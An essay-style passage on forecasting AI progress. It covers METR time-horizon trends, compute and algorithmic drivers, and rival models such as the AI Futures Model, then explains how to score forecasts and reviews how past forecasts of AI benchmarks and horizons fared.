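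The ECI accelerated in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, which gives some support to the mechanism. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in April, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Break dates are uncertain by months, so the gap doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause, but other changes may have contributed.

The weakest assumption is that no other source of progress will replace the boost from reinforcement learning when it ends. Another assumption is that gains depend on the amount of reinforcement learning. If developers learn to get more from each unit of compute, gains can continue after reinforcement learning's share of compute stops growing.

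### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that progress may speed up even if compute growth slows. It starts from METR's exponential trend in time horizons, which limits on chips, energy, investment and hiring can slow and AI help with research can speed up. Growth can also speed up if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters expect this because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

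The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The next is AI that chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researchers, possibly followed by rapid self-improvement. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a median of late 2030. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Lifland's 80% range runs from mid-2027 to 2085.

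The AI Futures Project admits that some of the model's values come from data and the rest are guesses. The most important guess is how much easier each doubling becomes. According to METR, changing this value alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An infinite horizon at some point in the future is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend begins.

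METR's simpler model, by the researcher Thomas Kwa, drops that assumption and cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8. Its equation for algorithmic progress resembles Whitfill and colleagues', with labor added. As AI automates a fraction f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so the speed-up in labor is

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles the labor available for each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction of tasks automated, f, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, that increase takes between 7 and 20 months.

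Compute growth slows after 2029 in this model too, but the median date for 99% automation is still 2032, because by the time growth slows, AI has taken over too much of the work for the slowdown to prevent it. Kwa wanted to back-test the model but thought this was probably impossible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

| | Compute slowdown | Temporary boost | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
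| Mechanism | Larger training runs and more experiments raise horizons | Reinforcement learning grows quickly until it uses much of training compute | AI increasingly helps to develop better AI |
| Dated prediction | Month-long horizon at 50% in 2033 | Return to 7-month doublings by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | Automated Coder, median mid-2032 after Lifland's adjustments |
| Weakest assumption | Research labor is not the bottleneck | Nothing replaces the boost | How much easier each doubling becomes |

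### What happened to compute in 2026

Compute spending has not slowed yet. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on growth.

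Whitfill and colleagues don't predict a slowdown until about 2028, so these figures don't contradict the slowdown itself, but their dates already look too late. The original seven-month trend reached a week-long horizon in early 2028, and their forecast delayed it to about 2030. Models were reportedly finishing week-long tasks by November 2026. Those reports aren't a measured 50% horizon, but that can hardly explain a gap of three years. The version with a falling γ, which put the milestone in about 2035, looks even further off. Both forecasts went wrong because they started from a slope that was too low, even before any slowdown in compute.

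Anthropic has since said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to an OpenAI proposal about limits on AI development, and credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan even thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

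This counts against forecasts that use the size of the largest training run as their only driver. It matters less for Whitfill and colleagues, because their model also includes experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But they assume that training and experimental compute grow together. Under their estimates, if experimental compute grew fourfold a year and training runs stopped growing, horizons would double only every 14 months. The 10^26 figure is only an upper limit on the size of Anthropic's runs, so outsiders can't tell how fast those runs have grown or how far the assumption has failed.

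### How fast algorithms are improving

If algorithms matter more than the size of training runs, a forecast needs an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates vary widely. The last column of the table below shows the doubling time each estimate implies if training compute grows fourfold a year and γ is 0.45.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
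| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 6.9 months |
| METR's simpler model (assumed) | 5-fold | 6.1 months |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold | 5.8 months |

Whitfill and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher rate for developers matching an ability that others have already reached. A critic replied that the result depends on models whose developers made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute, which makes their successors look unusually efficient. This higher rate is therefore a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

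None of the three rates in the table explains a doubling time of 3.6 months. Explaining it would require an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year, or a γ of 0.73 combined with Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain. A higher γ is plausible because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 predate the large-scale use of reinforcement learning, and extra compute may now have a larger effect.

Compute and algorithms may not be separate causes of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A forecaster who measured efficiency only at the frontier would credit the whole gain to the algorithm, although most of it appeared because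 the runs had grown. If compute growth then slowed, efficiency gains would slow too, and a forecast that extended the two trends separately would be too high.

### Whether the boost has ended

The claim that growth would slow in 2026 has not held up so far. METR's November update still gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, nearly 7 points above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Growth could still return to the slower pace in 2027.

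The argument may have been right about reinforcement learning all the same. Developers train a model in two main stages, first to predict text (pretraining) and then with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better, and the second stage doesn't affect it. The figures that 机器之心 gives for OpenAI's models show how much that stage once contributed:

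| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. Similarly, it rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss stayed at 0.279.

In 2026 pretraining started to improve quickly again. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in the November model. OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to METR's analysis in Radar Digital, but scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that reinforcement learning now adds less than it did, as the forecasters predicted, and better pretraining has made up for it. Another is that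 a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. If the first explanation is right, the forecasters correctly expected a real driver of progress to weaken, but their forecast failed because they hadn't considered what else might speed up.

### Whether AI is already helping

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. It thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, which favors models with a feedback loop. Evidence from other sources is weaker. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

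In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the faster fall in the company's pretraining loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models and could conceivably produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's McCandlish also expects AI's growing share of algorithmic research to speed up progress, even without much larger training runs.

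In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates back by three to five years, largely because it came to expect AI to help less before coding was fully automated. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it may have moved them too far, while OpenAI's account suggests otherwise. Neither comes close to refuting the model, because its range of 2027 to 2085 is compatible with almost anything that could have happened in 2026. Yearly predictions of how much AI would speed up research would be easier to test.

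All of these forecasts also leave out the possibility that companies will deliberately slow down. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. A single six-week delay shifts the company's trend line six weeks to the right without changing its slope. If a company that normally released a new generation every 26 weeks added six weeks to every cycle, its slope would fall by about a fifth.

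### Applying the method to another benchmark

The hardest step is choosing the driver of progress, because a good fit to past results is almost no evidence that a driver caused them. Compute, staff, revenue and the number of AI papers have all grown roughly exponentially, so any of them will track a steadily rising benchmark. A forecaster needs cases in which one driver changed while the others stayed much the same. Model families such as Llama can provide these for training compute, and models with similar pretraining but different amounts of reinforcement learning can provide them for the reinforcement learning stage.

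The forecaster next chooses a scale, which for a single benchmark is usually the logit of the score. Suppose the best score is 50% and its logit has risen by 1.2 a year while compute grew fourfold a year (the numbers are invented). If both trends continue, the score reaches 92% in two years. If compute instead grows only twofold a year, the logit rises by 0.6 a year and the score reaches 77% in the same time. This calculation assumes that the past rate includes compute's effect on algorithms and that this effect is immediate. In practice, a company needs time to install chips, run experiments and train a model, so the forecaster should add a lag.

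A forecast of the driver should rest on evidence other than benchmark data, such as construction plans, chip orders or company budgets. Total spending can mislead because much of it pays for serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. If other companies do the same, forecasters will be able to use research compute directly. Whitfill and colleagues have released a web tool that converts any assumed path of compute into a path for METR's time horizon.

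### Signs of a wrong driver

If a forecast attributes progress to the wrong cause, the first sign is often a change in the ratio between their growth rates. Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth was about 1. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If spending on compute grows three- or fourfold a year, the ratio of horizon growth to spending growth, measured in doublings, is 1.7 to 2.1. Falling compute prices lower the ratio somewhat, because compute then grows faster than spending. But to bring the ratio back to 1, a dollar would have to buy about three times as much compute each year, which is much faster than chips normally improve.

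Comparing models or companies at the same date also helps test a proposed cause of progress. GPT-4.5 had a much better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so pretraining loss can't be the only driver of ability. If compute were the only driver, and spending were a good guide to compute, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending should make its progress about 26% faster than OpenAI's, whose spending grew threefold. Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year and OpenAI's by about 16.4, which makes Anthropic's rise nearly 80% faster. The comparison is rough because the indexes use different tests, but it suggests that something besides compute contributes to progress.

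Timing can also reveal the error. If the measure slows before the driver does, the driver can't have caused the slowdown. If the driver slows and the measure stays on trend for longer than the expected lag, something else is now driving it.

A forecaster can decide beforehand what would make them give up their first choice of driver, so that they don't just switch to another after a forecast fails. For example, someone who relied on compute in late 2025 might have promised to stop treating it as the sole driver if the ratio stayed above 1.5 for a year. They may already have to do so, depending on how much cheaper computation has become.

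## Scoring rival forecasts, and how past ones have done

Later results can show which of two rival forecasts was closer, but the forecasters first have to agree on what counts as a result. METR usually needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and has not published time horizons for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. "The longest time horizon at the end of 2026" could therefore mean that of the best model released by then, or the highest estimate METR has published by then. The forecasters should write down which they mean, which version of the test they will use, whose figures they will accept, and what they will do if those figures never appear.

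### Scoring by probability

Each side then states a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result.

The logarithm is there to keep forecasters honest. Suppose the score were the probability itself, and someone believed an event was 70% likely. Saying 70% would earn 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but saying 100% would earn 0.70, so exaggeration would pay. With the logarithm, someone who believes p and says q expects

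p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. Saying 100% risks an infinitely bad score. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if forecasters do best by stating what they really believe.

The difference between two logarithmic scores also shows how far to shift belief from one forecast to the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability the line gave the result ÷ probability the rival gave it)

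### A worked example

Suppose a straight line predicts a time horizon of 8 hours for the next frontier model, and a rival curve predicts 4.9 hours. Each of these invented forecasts is a normal distribution in log₂ hours with a standard deviation, s, of 0.5 doublings. The result is 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Line | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 8 hours | 4.9 hours |
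| The same in log₂ hours | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| Distance from the result (3.58) | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Probability density at the result | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| The same, allowing for measurement error | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The density is the probability per doubling close to the result. The ratio of the two densities is

e^((1.29² − 0.58²)/(2s²))

With s = 0.5, this favors the line by about 14 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now give the line a 93% probability.

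But 12 hours is only an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.72 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings, nearly twice the spread of either forecast. The variances add, which makes s² equal to 0.5² + 0.95², or 1.15. The ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should give the line only 64%. (The real interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, so this is an approximation.)

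A single result from a nearly saturated test should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. Restoring the 14 to 1 would take about five independent results like this one. Five models tested on the same tasks would provide less evidence, because any error in the tasks affects them all.

The two sides can also work out beforehand whether a result is likely to decide between their forecasts. If the line is right and the forecasts are d doublings apart, the typical ratio in its favor is e^(d²/(2s²)). Here d is 0.71, so the typical ratio is 2.7 to 1 with perfect measurement and only 1.2 to 1 with METR's error. With that error, one result would typically give 20 to 1 only once the forecasts were 2.6 doublings apart, when the line's forecast would be about six times its rival's.

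A forecast can beat its rival and still be far off, so it helps to check where the result fell in each distribution. Allowing for measurement error, 12 hours is at the 71st percentile of the trend line's forecast and the 89th of the rival's, so neither forecast has failed.

### When to average the forecasts

With odds of only 1.8 to 1, it would be a mistake to discard the rival. A forecaster can combine the two in a mixture, which gives each possible result the probability

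w × (line's probability) + (1 − w) × (rival's probability)

where w is the current weight on the line. With equal weights, the mixture always gives the result at least half the probability that the better forecast gave it. If the forecaster updates the weights after every result, the mixture's total loss to the better forecast never exceeds that factor of 2, however many results come in. Someone who picks one forecast and picks wrongly can lose by any factor. In the example without measurement error, the mixture does 1.9 times worse than the line and 7.6 times better than the rival.

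Averaging forecasts helps most when the evidence can't yet show which one is better and they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. It helps little if they share a mistake, such as starting from an inflated time horizon. Once one forecast has nearly all the weight, the average is almost the same as that forecast.

The forecaster should average the probabilities, not just the curves. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 8 and 4.9 hours is 6.3 hours, but keeping a spread of 0.5 doublings around it would ignore the disagreement between the forecasts. Averaging the probabilities includes that disagreement and gives a spread of 0.61 doublings.

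*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, combines three estimates of when its coding milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive in a weighted mixture. The estimates are based on time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters gave the most weight to the estimate based on programmer speed-up, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

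Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, got nearly the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the parameters for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Agreement between three forecasters working separately would have been much stronger evidence.

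### Steinhardt's contest

Past AI forecasts include large misses in both directions. One of the best-known dates from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores each June from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks that models have long since saturated. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that typically pays them according to a proper scoring rule. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

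On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. The gain in logits was about four times what they expected. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Of the four benchmarks, only the one that tests whether models can recognize deliberately altered images improved more slowly than predicted.

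The size of the MATH miss depended partly on timing, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes it as raising the record from 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high had the deadline been a day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought removing that limit would probably not have saved the MATH forecast, though it might have saved the one for MMLU.

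Some forecasts did better the next year. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, but Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. The MATH result that counted was 69.6%, from a paper that also reported a method scoring about 10 points higher. The rules excluded that method because of the training data it used.

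### Forecasts of the time horizon

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 predicted that each doubling of time horizons would take less time than the last. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read its graph as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest 50% horizon, and METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the commenter's reading, the graph was too high by a factor of nine, or about three doublings.

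The graph turned out to have an error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the results with both the published curve and a central path from the underlying model. The 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of the central path. The published curve is the right one to score the forecast against, because readers relied on it. The central path is a fairer test of the idea behind the forecast, but the project chose it afterwards.

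The central path also looks too steep for 2026. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, at 4 hours. Going from 4 hours to 120 takes 4.9 doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

The project also graded *AI 2027* as a whole. Early in 2026 it found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August it raised that figure to between 70% and 90%. But the August grading left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, so part of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions. One of the omitted forecasts had clearly missed, predicting 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when the best score was 74.5%.

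Other parts of *AI 2027* have done better. It forecast that AI would speed up research on algorithms 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In August the project thought progress was well behind this forecast. But METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic in November, which Zvi describes as several months ahead of the scenario. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because METR's covers one company and includes causes other than AI.

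In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5's time horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching eight hours required 1.8 more doublings. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken until late August 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, which would have brought the date forward to April.

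Schrittwieser's forecast that models would "work for a full day" was right by METR's 50% horizon, and came true early. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At 80% reliability, however, Naam's figure for Mythos is 4 hours, which is less than a full day. Agents also fell short on real work at OpenAI, where even in October they completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Someone who took the forecast to mean reliable work in an office could fairly call it wrong.

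The clearest recent forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra went higher than the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because recent growth might have been faster.

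By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A normal curve in log₂ hours that roughly matches the January percentiles gives about a 1% chance of that. Cotra made the change after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate alone would not have justified such a large revision, but Cotra also had evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and that AI agents had written programs as large as a web browser, though imperfectly.

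The January forecast may still be closer than the revision. If METR measures a horizon of about 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reported, the January median would be 0.7 doublings too low, and a guess of 100 hours would be 1.3 doublings too high.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH | 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 logits too low |
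| Hypermind, MMLU | 2021 | June 2022 | 57% | 68% | 0.5 logits too low |
| *AI 2027*, published graph, 80% horizon | April 2025 | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 27 minutes | 3.2 doublings too high |
| Schrittwieser, read as a 50% horizon | September 2025 | Mid-2026 | 8 hours | 12 hours by February | 0.6 doublings too low |
| Cotra, 50% horizon | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | Perhaps 40 hours | Perhaps 0.7 doublings too low |

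### Slowdowns forecast too early

Astral Codex Ten's mock hall of fame includes Ge and colleagues' curve, which later results soon contradicted. The International Energy Agency's projections of solar power are in second place. Year after year, they showed new installations leveling off almost at once, while real installations kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates are in third place. They repeatedly showed the decline easing, but the rates kept falling as before. South Korea's rate may have leveled off in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

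A rough calculation shows how badly a forecaster can score by giving a slowdown a high probability every year. Suppose one forecaster gives a trend a 50% chance of breaking each year, and another gives it 10%. If the trend holds for ten years and breaks in the eleventh, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.5¹¹, or 0.05%. The second gave it 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1, or 3.5%, which is about 70 times as high, even though the trend did eventually break.

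These two cases are weaker evidence than they look on a graph. The dozen wrong projections of solar power all concern one trend and probably repeat one mistake, so counting them as a dozen separate failures overstates the evidence. The Energy Agency also presents its scenarios as the consequences of particular policies, not as predictions, so some of the misses may be due to policy changes. Alexander chose the examples to make a point about people who predict a slowdown too soon. Someone making the opposite point could choose airspeed records or processor clock speeds.

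At least one dated forecast of an AI slowdown is still open. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the boost from reinforcement learning would run out in 2026 or 2027.

### Records that include the ordinary forecasts

Famous misses are a poor sample, because people rarely write about forecasts that were roughly right. A survey that reports every question avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead:

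| Benchmark | Starting score, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. In logits, the forecasters expected about half the actual gain on Cybench and twice the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. Their worst miss was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion.

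Cotra, who came third in that survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. So the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI fits the 2022 forecasts much better than the 2025 ones. The 2025 forecasters were also a different group, mostly junior people in AI who expected very rapid progress, so the survey doesn't show that forecasters in general have improved.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Those predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be excellent if most of the predictions were unlikely to come true, but poor if most were nearly certain.

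Cotra did give probabilities for ten other forecasts for 2026. Five were tasks that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five were harder tasks with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written in August, Cotra counts two of the easier tasks as done (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad) and a third, making a simple video game, as probably done. AI had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, publishing original mathematics. The probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, so the results were already close to that with more than four months left, though Cotra judged that progress was running 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Cotra also notes that the list is biased,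 because the tasks had to be easy to specify and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Short periods and lost measures

Nearly all these AI forecasts looked ahead a year or less. By Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has an 88% chance of lasting one more year but only a 41% chance of lasting ten. Straight-line forecasts could therefore do well in most one-year tests and still usually fail over a decade. Each success is also weak evidence. If one forecaster gave the trend an 88% chance of lasting the year and another gave it 70%, a year in which it lasts favors the first by only 1.26 to 1. Several forecasts of the same measure in the same year aren't independent tests, because one surprise affects them all.

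A measure can also stop working before the forecast's target date. When Cotra made the January forecast, METR's tasks could not reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, and Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Suppose a trend line predicts a time horizon of 24 hours and a rival forecast predicts 12, each with a spread of one doubling. An exact result of 48 hours would favor the trend line by 4.5 to 1. If METR can report only "more than 16 hours", the scorer has to compare the probabilities the forecasts gave to any result above 16 hours, which are 72% and 34%, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. That ratio would be the same even if the true horizon were 500 hours, so the forecast that expected the larger increase gets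 no extra credit for how far the result exceeded 16 hours.

New tasks may not fully solve this, because long projects are often collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra argues that much of the work that takes people months can be split among several of them, and that few tasks are truly a year long. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Two sides betting on a horizon of several weeks should agree beforehand whether to measure it by one person's time or a team's.

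### Benchmarks that models can barely start

Back-tests avoid both selection and waiting, since a researcher can test one method at many points in the past. Epoch AI did this for benchmark scores and compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), three years before its comparison of eight curves over time. The data covered models of 36 sizes in 11 families, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. They hid the results of the models trained with the most compute and predicted them from the rest.

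The average error in predicting overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, another large collection of tasks, was 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. That is accurate enough to be useful in the middle of the range, but less so near the top, where 6 points could be the difference between 90% and 96%. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some. The method predicts scores for a given amount of compute, so forecasting a score for a given date also requires an estimate of how compute will grow.

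Even the overall scores were hard to predict from weak models alone, because a benchmark can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply. The economist Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes this the main objection to extrapolating. Erdil accepts that trends are often the best guide to the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil cites a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and answering questions.

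Erdil proposes estimating the difficulty of such tasks from the human brain instead. Suppose AI developers have so far used up to 10³⁰ operations on finding good algorithms, and evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵ to find the brain's. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 15 powers of ten between them, and developers cover three of those by 2030, they have a 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the reasoning, then argues that the true chance is probably well above that. The estimate doesn't need a benchmark trend, but it depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

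Later results support Erdil's objection more clearly than the alternative. The first top score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, and 13 months later the top score was 41.3%. A straight line in percentage points from zero to the first score would have predicted almost none of that rise. Scores on MATH had made a similar jump from 6.9%, and a commenter on Steinhardt's first post recalled that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter suggested collecting such histories to see how quickly scores usually rise after a benchmark appears. When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, these histories would give a forecaster a better starting point than a line through two or three low scores.
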